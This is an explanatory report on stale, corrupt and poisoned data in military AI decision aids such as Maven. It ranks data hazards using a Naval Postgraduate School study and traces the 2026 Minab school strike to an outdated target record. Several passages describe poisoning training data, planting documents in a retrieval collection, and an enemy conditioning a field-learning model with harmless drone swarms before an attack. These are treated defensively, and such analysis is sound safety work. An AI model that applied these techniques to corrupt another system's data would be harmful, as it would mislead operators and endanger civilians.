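# Corrupt and outdated data in military AI decision aids: audits, backups and re-testing

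## What data a military decision aid uses and how they go wrong

A military decision aid is software that sorts information about a battlefield and recommends an action to a human, who decides. Some aids propose targets to attack. Others identify the aircraft and missiles that threaten a ship or a base and suggest which weapon to use against each. Both kinds use stored data as well as live sensor readings, so an aid can recommend the wrong action even when its software works as designed. The stored data may be out of date, giving a building's former use or an enemy missile's former range, or may include a figure that somebody mistyped or an intruder changed. Analysts, database administrators, engineers and testers share the work of preventing these errors, and they need to know which data are wrong and in what way before they can choose a remedy.

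### From sensor report to recommendation

Much of the public evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes, which Palantir supplies. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The platform puts many data feeds on one map. When an operator clicks on an object, it becomes a "detection" and enters a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and helps the staff find the aircraft, ship or ground unit best placed to strike. Officers select a proposal and start it from the same screen. The feeds include radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

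A military decision aid uses stored data at nearly every step, though the operator may never look at them. The software must have been trained on earlier images of missile launchers to label a shape in a new image as one. It needs the missile's range to rank the launcher as dangerous, and a record of the clinic next to the launcher to warn that the clinic is there.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give a hypothetical case that shows how an error in those records can affect successive estimates. Analysts ask an aid for targets and receive a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. One analyst picks a target and requests strike options. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The aid returns a plan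 with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of harm. If the record of the neighbouring buildings is wrong, both estimates are wrong, even though the second looks like a check on the first. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software shapes the decision before the human makes it. They also point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover these aids.

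### Present use

Maven spread quickly in 2026. It had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The US air and missile campaign against Iran had begun between those counts, on 28 February. By March, every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations around the world) was using Maven, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new licence opened accounts to all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves, on 1 October, and that some 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit. The Army has put Maven into the core curriculum of its staff college.

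Defense Department officials told Terrill's outlet that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign, or about 20 an hour. Stanley credits the platform with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. These are the Pentagon's own figures, and they don't show how much of the target selection the software did. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war. Still, at 340 targets a day, staff have little time to check each record, so more depends on whether the records are already accurate.

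NATO's military headquarters in Belgium uses a version of Maven to follow Russian troop movements. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian news report that relays The Times, says NATO announced full operational capability on 30 June. *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, a Bulgarian report, says the announcement means only that NATO has accredited the software for its secret network, and that not all the data feeds and trained staff are in place yet. This interpretation seems more useful here, because an aid with missing feeds relies more on the data already in its databases. The Bulgarian report also likens Maven's design to that of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system.

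### Four stores of data

A military decision aid can draw on four data stores, which differ in who maintains them and how long a correction takes to reach the user.

| Store | Who maintains it | How often it changes | When a correction takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: the examples from which a model learned | The model's developer | When the developer prepares a new version | Only after retraining |
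| Reference data: records the aid looks up while running | Intelligence agencies and command staffs | When an analyst revises an entry, which may be after days or years | At the next lookup, if the aid reads the revised record and not an older copy |
| Live feeds: current sensor and unit reports | Sensor operators and reporting units | From second to second, or with each report | With the next report |
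| Retrieved documents: texts a language model consults before it answers | The offices that write them, and whoever runs the search index | As documents arrive | Once the index holds the new text and no longer offers the old one |

Training data might be labelled pictures of launchers, or simulated attacks and their outcomes. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit the examples. The model then runs without the examples, so correcting one changes nothing in the field until somebody retrains the model. Retraining on secret data is costly. Harper quotes the same Pentagon official, James Mazol, as saying that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on a classified data set. Small tools may get new versions sooner. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* mentions a Palantir product inside Maven that coordinates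 and retrains AI agents for US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo.

Errors in commercial language models are harder to correct because the company normally keeps the training data. The military can ask for a new version or include correct information with its questions, but it cannot correct the training data itself. Klare writes that Maven gained Anthropic's model Claude in late 2024, and that the government has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI. Changing suppliers replaces everything the model has learned at once, including its errors, and introduces new errors that nobody has yet found.

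Developers also need data to test a model. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) summarises a Naval Postgraduate School project that included a hazard analysis of air and missile defence aids. It lists evaluation and validation, along with training and operation, as uses that need sound data. If testers take their cases from the same faulty source as the training examples, they will score the model as correct when it repeats the fault.

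Reference data include target lists, descriptions of enemy weapons, and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency runs the old central database of foreign forces and facilities, MIDB, and is building its more automated replacement, MARS. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official Marine Corps message that describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belong to the Defense Department. Palantir, which operates the software, can therefore keep it running perfectly while a record in it is ten years old. A Pentagon memo of 9 March ordered the transfer of the platform's administration and oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office by the end of September. Unless someone records who is responsible for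 each data source during such a handover, that duty may lapse unnoticed.

Live feeds come from people as well as sensors. Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) describes a reporting tool inside Maven that is mandatory for all Marine units from 7 July. Units enter structured data points instead of writing narrative reports, and software combines the entries into a dashboard for commanders. This saves time and makes reports easier to compare, but it probably removes some details that help readers judge a report. A written report may say that the observer saw a launcher at dusk from a long way off, but a form that only asks for the launcher's type can't record this unless its designers add a field for it.

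The fourth store exists because a language model's training ends on a certain date and does not cover a user's private files. In a method called retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. During the Iran campaign, Transportation Command built a similar tool in Maven that collected incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as changes in permission to fly over a country. According to Terrill's report, about 6 million pages of text pass through Maven each day. That is too much for people to proofread, and adding a newer document to a collection does not by itself remove the old one.

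### Corrupt, overwritten, outdated and poisoned

Data are corrupt when something has damaged or wrongly altered their content, by accident or on purpose. A failing disk can corrupt data, and so can running a conversion from miles to kilometres twice.

Databases normally stay current by overwriting, which means replacing an old value with a new one in the same place. If the new value is wrong, overwriting corrupts the record. Even if the new value is right, the old one is permanently lost, and an investigator will later need it to learn what the aid showed on a given day.

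Outdated data, also called stale data, were correct when recorded but no longer match the world, even though the record itself has not changed. Training data also go out of date. If the enemy changes after a model is trained, the model becomes less accurate, and engineers call this a form of drift.

Poisoning is deliberate corruption that makes a model learn or retrieve something false. Rosen and Anderson-Samways apply the term only to training data, where an adversary's changes can teach a model subtly wrong behaviour that is hard to detect afterwards. The term also fits a document planted in a retrieval collection, because the effect on the answer is similar and the attacker needs no access to the training process. Rosen and Anderson-Samways class false signals sent to a sensor separately, as manipulation of inputs during operations. These signals may leave every stored record intact.

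A record can also be false from the day it was entered, because someone misread a photograph or an informant lied. Such a record is neither corrupt nor outdated in the senses above, which affects the choice of remedy.

### One wrong range in four places

Suppose an enemy has extended the range of an anti-ship missile from 120 to 180 kilometres (the figures here are invented), and a launcher stands 150 kilometres from a friendly ship. The decision aid should recommend treating the launcher as a threat, since the ship is 30 kilometres inside its range.

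If the reference record still gives the missile's range as 120 kilometres, the aid calculates that the ship is 30 kilometres out of reach. It ranks the launcher low and recommends that the ship hold its position. If an analyst changes the record to 180 kilometres, the next calculation reverses the result.

The error could instead be in the training data. If the model learned from simulated attacks in which no launcher beyond 120 kilometres ever hit a ship, it gives a low threat score to any launcher farther away. The model does not store this limit as a number that someone can edit. An analyst may correct the range in the reference record and see the new figure on the screen, but the threat score barely changes. Engineers have to rerun the simulations with the longer range, retrain the model and test it again.

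A live feed usually reports what is where, and the aid uses that report to look up a weapon's range in a database. Suppose the database correctly lists the old missile at 120 kilometres and the new one at 180, but the two launchers look alike and a unit reports a new one as the old type. The aid will then give the range as 120 kilometres instead of 180, and checking the database would not reveal the error. The unit must correct its report, and someone should check whether the mistaken identification has been copied into a target list, where it will remain after the feed is corrected.

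Finally, suppose an officer asks a language model how far the missile can fly. The document collection it searches holds a 2023 assessment that puts the range at 120 kilometres and a 2026 assessment that puts it at 180. The search returns the older one because its wording is closer to the question, so the model answers 120 kilometres and correctly cites the 2023 assessment. Correcting the database does not fix this error. The person who runs the index has to withdraw the old assessment, or mark it as superseded and make sure the search takes account of the mark.

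These errors can occur together. Disagreement between the stores is then useful, because an officer who sees 180 in one window and 120 in another has a reason to question the figures. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the database entry, the simulations and the document may all be based on the 2023 assessment and so amount to one source.

The same difficulty affects plans for a single authoritative source. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency is pursuing one for supply data. With one master record, corrections reach every user and forgotten copies do less damage, but mistakes also reach every user, and there is no second record to compare them with. A single record seems better where somebody has the duty and the time to check it, and worse otherwise.

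### Why the kind of fault decides the remedy

Backups help with lost or damaged data, but not with outdated data. If a clerk overwrites a missile's range of 180 with 120, an administrator can copy the right value back from a clean restore point, a saved copy known to predate the corruption. But if the range was 120 and the enemy lengthened it after the last backup, every saved copy still contains 120. Restoring can also make matters worse, because a copy made before last week's revision brings back the old figure along with the lost records.

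Checks for tampering have a similar limit. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. By comparing today's hash with one from last year, an auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the file, but not whether its contents were accurate then or are now. According to a preliminary military assessment that Klare cites, the intelligence maps behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, failed to show that a former part of a military base had long since become a school. The maps would presumably have passed a hash check despite this error.

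Provenance is more helpful for old or doubtful data. It records where a piece of data came from, when, and who changed it. Provenance would show that the figure of 120 kilometres rests on one assessment from 2023, but an analyst would still need fresh evidence about the missile to find the new figure. Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, likewise needs evidence about the building beyond the entry under review.

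Poisoning requires both approaches and extra work. Administrators must find out when the tampering began, or they may restore a copy that already contains it. If the false data was used in training, cleaning the files does not change the model, so engineers must retrain it or go back to a version from before the attack. The earlier version will lack anything the model correctly learned after it was saved. Either way, engineers must run a regression test on the replacement to check that the update has not broken anything that worked before.

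## Ranking the data hazards: a ship-defence example

Few offices have the staff to apply every remedy to every record, so most must decide which data faults to tackle first. A common tool for this is a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, scores each item for likelihood and harm, and attaches a remedy. Cruz, Hoopes and three colleagues (2021) did one for air and missile defence aids in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. They were systems engineering students at the Naval Postgraduate School, advised by Bonnie Johnson, who led the school's wider project on the safety of such aids. They give a reason for almost every score, so readers can check their work. Several scores fail this check, but the method is sound and the ranking is fairly easy to repair.

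### The destroyer and the drones

A US destroyer patrols contested waters. Before the ship sailed, developers trained its decision aid on a range of threats. Since then, the ship's sensors have recorded several swarms of drones, all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. A much smaller swarm now approaches. The aid finds nothing in its data to mark this swarm as a threat, so it recommends no action, and the drones attack.

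The data in this story were accurate but too narrow. The earlier swarms really were harmless, so there was no corrupt entry to find, but the records included no example of a small swarm that attacked.

In a variant of the scenario, the enemy causes this deliberately. It sends small swarms of surveillance drones past the ship until the model classes such swarms as harmless, then sends armed drones of similar size and behaviour. This has the same effect as data poisoning, although no intruder has altered a file. File hashes would match, and an auditor would find the labels correct.

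The trick works only if the model trains on the recordings. Cruz and colleagues assume that the aid keeps learning at sea. If the model is fixed at release, the enemy has to wait until developers add the patrol's recordings to the next training set. That delay gives the developers a chance to ask why so many similar drones turned up in one place.

Simulation results suggest how much correct identification can help a ship defend itself. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, summarises a thesis by Daniel Edwards on a ship that uses a laser against drone swarms. The ship won 106 of 161 simulated fights (66%) when it shot at the closest drone first, and 100 of 112 (89%) when it shot at the armed drone first. The better tactic only works if the crew or the aid can tell which drone is armed. Edwards did not test what happens when that information is wrong, but a ship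 with an outdated description of the armed drone would presumably lose some of the 23-point advantage.

### From mishap to remedy

Cruz and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a mishap and branches down to its possible causes. Here, the mishap is hostile drones hitting the ship. Two hazards could lead to it: the aid misidentifies the swarm, or it identifies the swarm correctly but recommends an ineffective response. Each hazard branches into failure modes, the particular faults that could cause it. For example, outdated data on enemy tactics could lead the aid to label a hostile swarm harmless, and the drones could then damage the ship.

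A second tree starts from the opposite mistake, in which the ship fires on harmless drones. The authors think this may not be a safety concern in itself, and worry mainly that it could provoke an attack. That seems too lenient, because the same error could involve an aircraft with people in it. Their concluding chapter recounts how the USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, killing everyone on board.

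Each failure mode then gets a score for likelihood, in five steps from low to high, and one for impact, in five steps from negligible to critical. A grid combines the two scores into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. The last step is to choose a remedy and decide whether to apply it before or after deployment. Outdated data on enemy tactics, for example, have a medium likelihood and a serious impact, which makes them a moderate risk. The remedy is to update the data at least once a month, and before the aid goes to sea, engineers must design it to accept such updates.

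Six of the study's entries concern data. One, corrupt or incorrect data, comes from a list of hazards common to computer systems, and the other five come from the destroyer scenario.

| Data hazard | Likelihood and impact | Rating in 2021 | Remedy | When to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or incorrect data | Medium high, critical | High | Backups, audits, testing updates before implementation | After deployment |
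| Meaningless patterns | Medium high, critical | High | Better algorithms, updates, studies of how friendly forces behave | Before and after |
| Outdated data on enemy tactics | Medium, serious | Moderate | Updates at least monthly | Before and after |
| Outdated data on enemy forces | Medium, serious | Moderate | Updates at least monthly | After deployment |
| Weighting of new data against old | Medium low, serious | Moderate | Programming a method of prioritisation | Before and after |
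| Overwritten or lost training data | Low, moderate | Low | Backups, copies moved to a separate system | After deployment |

The destroyer scenario has four more failure modes: faulty algorithms, a leak of training data to the enemy, a late recommendation and an ineffective one.

### Meaningless patterns and the weight of new data

A meaningless pattern is a regularity in the training data that has nothing to do with the threat. Suppose every harmless swarm in the data arrived by daylight. A model could then score daylight as a sign of safety, and it would do well in testing if the test cases came from the same recordings. Fresh data help only if they break the coincidence, so twenty more harmless daylight swarms would strengthen the false pattern. Johnson suggests the more direct remedy of removing variables that don't cause the outcome, which requires someone who knows enough about drones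 to identify them.

The weighting problem arises whenever new observations join an older training set. In an invented example, the training set holds 40 small swarms, 20 of them hostile, and the aid raises an alarm whenever the hostile share is above 15%. The enemy then flies 60 harmless small swarms past the ship. If old and new examples count equally, the hostile share drops to 20 in 100, and the alarm still works. If each new example counts three times, the share drops to 20 in 220, or about 9%, and the aid raises no alarm when the real attack comes.

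Giving new data heavy weight therefore makes it easier for the enemy to deceive the aid, while giving it light weight makes the aid slower to reflect a real change in tactics. Cruz and colleagues name this hazard but don't quite deal with it. Their remedy is to program the aid to prioritise *threats* correctly, which is a separate question from how much weight to give old recordings relative to new ones.

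### Testing the ratings

The authors call the risks "unquantifiable" because the aids they studied were hypothetical, so they scored the risks from their own experience of security reviews and tactics. A difference of one step between two hazards is therefore weak evidence that one is worse. In their concluding chapter, they rate the probability of biased recommendations as low in one passage and medium high in another. They recommend a quantitative analysis once real aids exist.

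Old data appear under three headings, each with a different rating. Corrupt or incorrect data are rated high, partly because their likelihood is rated medium-high, and the only reason given for that likelihood is that data can go out of date without regular updates. Outdated data on the enemy, however, are rated moderate. An "out of date system" is rated low, though that entry is mostly about software patches.

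The moderate rating is also sensitive to small changes in likelihood or impact. Under the other heading, the authors give the same fault a medium-high likelihood. Using that likelihood here would make outdated enemy data a high risk, because elsewhere in the study a medium-high likelihood and a serious impact make a high risk. The risk would also be high if the likelihood stayed at medium and the impact rose from serious to critical. The authors call the impact serious because lives and assets are at stake, but they give the same reason for calling other impacts critical. The study does not explain why outdated data should get the lower impact rating.

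Overwriting is rated low in likelihood and only moderate in impact because the aid "should" have backups. Its score thus describes the risk that remains after the remedy, whereas the score for meaningless patterns describes the risk before any remedy, since the authors note that better information would reduce it. A manager who compares the two scores might conclude that overwriting is harmless and cut the budget for the backups that keep its score low.

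Some of the likelihoods follow from how the scenario was written. The authors assign a high likelihood to an ineffective recommendation because, in their scenario, the aid lacks the correct data by design. This likelihood doesn't show how often such aids would lack the right data in practice.

A more practical concern is that all the remedies for corrupt data come after deployment, but corruption can happen much earlier. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warns that hackers can poison a system with corrupt data during development as well as during operation. If somebody corrupts the training examples before release, a later backup will preserve the corrupt examples, and log audits on the ship will start too late to record the change. Early checks are hard, though, because military training data may be secret, may have to come from costly fleet exercises, and are difficult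 to validate (Johnson, 2021). One proposal from the school is a central Navy office that would index, validate and audit data sets and control who may use them. This would put at least some of the checking before training, where the 2021 ratings leave a gap.

Cruz and colleagues rate the destroyer scenario high overall and say that they took the average of all its risks. Its nine ratings are three high, five moderate and one low. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the average is 20 divided by 9, or about 2.2, which is closer to moderate. The study's ballistic missile scenario averages about 2.1 on the same scale and is rated moderate overall. In their conclusions, Cruz and colleagues score poor training data at 3 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for severity, which matches the combination of medium likelihood and serious severity that they rate as moderate elsewhere.

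An average is a poor way to reach a rating of High, though that rating may still be right. In a fault tree like this one, a single failure can cause the mishap, so each possible failure adds to the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine independent faults has a 5% chance of causing a disaster during a patrol. The average is 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Adding a few trivial hazards to the list would lower the average without making the ship safer.

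### Johnson's wider list of causes

A ranking can only cover hazards that somebody thought to list. Johnson gives a longer list of root causes of AI system failures, divided into those that arise before deployment and those that arise during operation.

Most of the causes that arise before deployment concern training data. The data may be biased, incomplete or corrupt, or may lack rare cases. Labels may be wrong, or items may be wrongly paired, as when a radar track is matched with another aircraft's identity. Developers may collect data badly or have no criterion for deciding how much is enough. Other causes concern the model, which may be too simple to fit even the training data, use an algorithm that doesn't suit the problem, or have been optimised for the wrong goal.

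In operation, the incoming data may be uncertain, wrong or corrupt. The model may predict inaccurately or be overfitted, matching its training examples closely but doing badly on new ones. The situation may be too complex for the system. Operators may make mistakes, distrust the aid or be unable to find out why it recommended something, and adversaries may hack it or feed it false data.

This list separates corruption in training data from corruption in operational data, while the 2021 ratings combine the two. The destroyer's problem fits under incompleteness and missing rare cases. But the list has no entry for outdated data. Incompleteness is the closest, but a complete data set can still go out of date. Johnson is well aware of this, and describes the constant change in enemy weapons and countermeasures as a race that the Pentagon has to run. But a team that used only the list of root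 causes as a checklist could miss outdated data.

Johnson also sorts the remedies into four strategies:

- *Inherently safe design* makes the model robust to uncertainty in its training data, for instance by leaving out variables that don't cause the outcome.
- *Safety reserves* add a margin, through more thorough validation of the data and more time for training.
- *Safe fail* keeps the system safe when it goes wrong, for example by alerting the operator and returning to manual control when the model is unsure.
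- *Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the design, such as audits, staff training and continued evaluation.

A safe-fail alert might have saved the destroyer in the original scenario, since a very small swarm was unlike anything in the aid's data. It would probably not help in the variant, where the enemy has made small swarms familiar, so the model would give a wrong answer with high confidence. People outside the system would have to notice that something was odd about the data, which is a reason to keep procedural safeguards even for an aid that can estimate its own uncertainty.

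### A corrected ranking

The study's grid is still usable if its users score every hazard as it stands before any remedy and give the same score for the same reason. If two hazards then tie, the one that is harder to notice should rank higher.

| Rank | Data hazard | Rating in 2021 | Corrected rating | What would justify a lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outdated data on enemy tactics and forces | Moderate | High | Recent evidence that the entries still match the enemy |
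| 2 | Corrupt data, before or after deployment | High | High | Checks on training data before release, and on every later update |
| 3 | Meaningless patterns | High | High | Good results on cases from a different source than the training data |
| 4 | Weighting of new data against old | Moderate | High if the aid learns in the field, otherwise moderate | Human review of new recordings before training |
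| 5 | Overwritten or lost training data | Low | Moderate | A successful trial restore from backup |

Outdated data rank first because data can become outdated without a mistake or an intruder, and a check for damage does not reveal the problem. The hazard has a medium-high likelihood and a serious impact, so its rating on the grid is high. The rating does not show whether monthly updates are frequent enough.

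Corrupt data still rank as a high risk after the paper's argument about old data is moved to the outdated-data hazard, where it belongs. That argument was the only support for rating the likelihood of corruption medium-high, so medium is a fairer guess, and medium likelihood with a critical impact is still high on the paper's grid. Updating more often to keep data current also makes corruption more likely, because each update can introduce an error. If one update in fifty carried an unnoticed fault (an invented rate), a ship that received twelve updates a year would have about a 22% chance of receiving at least one faulty one. An office that speeds up its updates should therefore expand its testing at the same time.

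The risk from meaningless patterns would also remain high if their likelihood were medium. They rank third because developers can look for them before release, whereas corruption can occur at any time while the aid is in service.

The rank of the weighting problem depends on the system's design. If patrol recordings feed straight into the model, the enemy can choose some of the training examples, so a likelihood rating of "medium low" is too low. If people review the recordings first, the paper's moderate rating seems about right.

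Lost training data come last because the loss does no harm until engineers want to retrain the model or investigators want to know what data it was trained on. The rating on the grid is moderate if backups are not assumed to exist. It can drop to low once an administrator has restored a copy and confirmed that it works, but a policy requiring backups is not enough. An overwritten weapon range in the reference data is more urgent because it can change the next recommendation, so it belongs with corrupt data in second place.

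These scores are judgements too, and they apply to an aid like the destroyer's. Johnson and colleagues recommend that risk analysis continue throughout design, development and implementation. A new type of enemy drone or a decision to let the aid learn at sea would be a good reason to score the list again.

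## How outdated target data led to the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. US target records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's military. The building had once been part of the base, but a fence had separated the two about ten years earlier. The record was therefore out of date, which is the top hazard in the corrected ranking above. Nobody has reported that the record was damaged or that an intruder changed it.

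The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the public account of the targeting process depends mostly on anonymous sources. Bloomberg reporters wrote the two fullest stories, both carried by the Los Angeles Times. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, from June, covers the databases. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), from September, relies on officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. CNN published two more stories in July. Aydogan (2026) summarises the one about warnings that commanders set aside in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, and Cohen describes delays in the inquiry in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The evidence about the building is firmer, because anyone can inspect the commercial satellite images.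 Straight Arrow News describes images from 2013 and 2016.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base stand in one compound | Satellite images, Straight Arrow News |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | Satellite images, Straight Arrow News |
| 2017 | Work on the dividing walls and entrances appears complete | Satellite images, Los Angeles Times, September |
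| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Satellite image, Los Angeles Times, September |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed sources, Los Angeles Times, June |
| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, and the database entry stays the same | Unnamed sources, Los Angeles Times, June |
| February 2026 | Staff load the site into Maven as an IRGC facility, and it becomes a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials, Los Angeles Times, September |
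| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds | Unnamed officials, Los Angeles Times, September |

Physical evidence also supports the last entry. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess.

### The death toll

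Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to nearly 200. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives the most detailed count, listing 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, for a total of 156. Amnesty International gives the same total and the same number of children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182, while Stewart and Zengerle (2026) cite Iranian officials as saying that more than 175 people died. Bloomberg's total fell from nearly 200 in June to "more than 150" in September, though its count of children rose from about 120 to at least 123.

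Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist who doubted some of the early figures, objecting that they all came from the Iranian authorities and asking what boys were doing at a girls' school. EFE reported that the school taught both boys and girls. Her objection about the source still has some force, because a Bulgarian summary of CNN's reporting attributes the figure of 156 dead to the local prosecutor. That figure is probably the best available, because it comes with a breakdown of the dead that adds up.

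### Ten years of missed corrections

The first safeguard was routine maintenance, in which analysts compare each record with recent evidence and correct it. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the IRGC site, was more than ten years old. Aydogan reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. That order makes some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, which is how the Minab record became wrong.

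The backlog was also an old problem. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. From 2017 the agencies did the same for several thousand targets in North Korea, which took more than a year and required new satellite images. A command that expects a war in a few weeks therefore can't count on updating a whole country's records in time.

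The New York Times found that targeting staff were using images of the site that nobody had updated for seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the playground were already there, so they were apparently recent enough to show a school. The site's label was even older. A newer image would have helped only if someone had used it to question the label, and people who believe they are looking at a naval base have little reason to do so.

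One analyst questioned the target data in 2019 and entered remarks in a digital intelligence tool. The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person. But the tool had no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, and the information never reached commanders. At least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically lacked that link. The analyst's work was sound, and the failure came in passing it on. Someone who enters a remark in an official system may reasonably assume that the people who need it will see it.

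Later reviews should have given the military more chances to correct the entry. Bloomberg's sources do not explain why those reviews failed. The reviewers may have missed the changes, or noticed them and, like the analyst, recorded them somewhere else. More training in reading images would help if the reviewers missed the changes, but if they recorded them elsewhere, it would only produce more remarks that nobody acts on.

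### MIDB and MARS

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and its accuracy often depends on people entering changes by hand. Bloomberg reporters read the Pentagon's current targeting doctrine, a non-public document that officials revised in April 2026. The doctrine makes MIDB the authoritative source for the military's target lists and no-strike lists, and a baseline source on foreign installations, forces and population concentrations.

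Both lists come from the same database, so comparing them is a weak check. If MIDB describes a building as a naval facility, planners can put it on a target list, and it will presumably be missing from the no-strike list because nobody has recorded a school there. An officer who compares the lists will find no conflict and may take this as confirmation that the target is military.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Six years later, the move to its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under the doctrine.

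Running two databases side by side creates extra work because a correction in one has to reach the other. Straight Arrow News traces the old Iranian data to both MIDB and MARS. If engineers copy an entry from MIDB into MARS, the newer system, they copy its mistakes too. MARS might have prevented the Minab error if its designers had connected it to the tool that held the analyst's remarks. The revised doctrine states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for targeting, which suggests that such connections are still missing.

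The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for both systems, did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions about MIDB's deficiencies or the mislabelled school. A spokesperson said that its analysts draw on all kinds of intelligence and work closely with the combatant commands. Those commands choose the targets, so they have duties of their own. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, the preliminary military inquiry found that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, used the agency's outdated data to generate the strike coordinates.

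### The checks in the last days

In late February the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials from the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that this order left less time to settle the target list. Several remaining checks could have kept the school off the list.

The military's target-development platform alerted users when old information needed to be verified again. According to the Bulgarian summary, staff needed a senior officer's approval to add a flagged site to the strike list. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders set the warnings aside and approved the strikes. Two of them said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. On this account, the software correctly flagged the data as old.

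Target vetting includes a review of any new imagery and of any disagreement about what the site is, but Pentagon doctrine lets commanders skip it. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable", and Centcom did vet targets before the campaign. So the option to skip vetting is at most part of the explanation. Either the vetters did not review this building, or they approved it as a target. They could easily have approved it if they worked from the same database entry and never saw the 2019 remarks.

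Reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looks odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested one at Minab. Either way, the order of these steps is a weakness, because comparing images is the best way to discover a new wall, but it starts only after someone has become suspicious.

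Civilian-harm specialists map the civilians near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. Officials from the inquiry said no one on the team reviewed the Minab site, which they blamed on the cuts and on a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it's unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site. It seems more likely to have done so than another check of MIDB, since people who map civilians start by looking for schools.

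Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked or discussed the Minab target with the Israeli military beforehand. Israel's files may have had the same error, but an ally's records are more likely to differ from MIDB than another American list drawn from it.

### The dispute over AI's part

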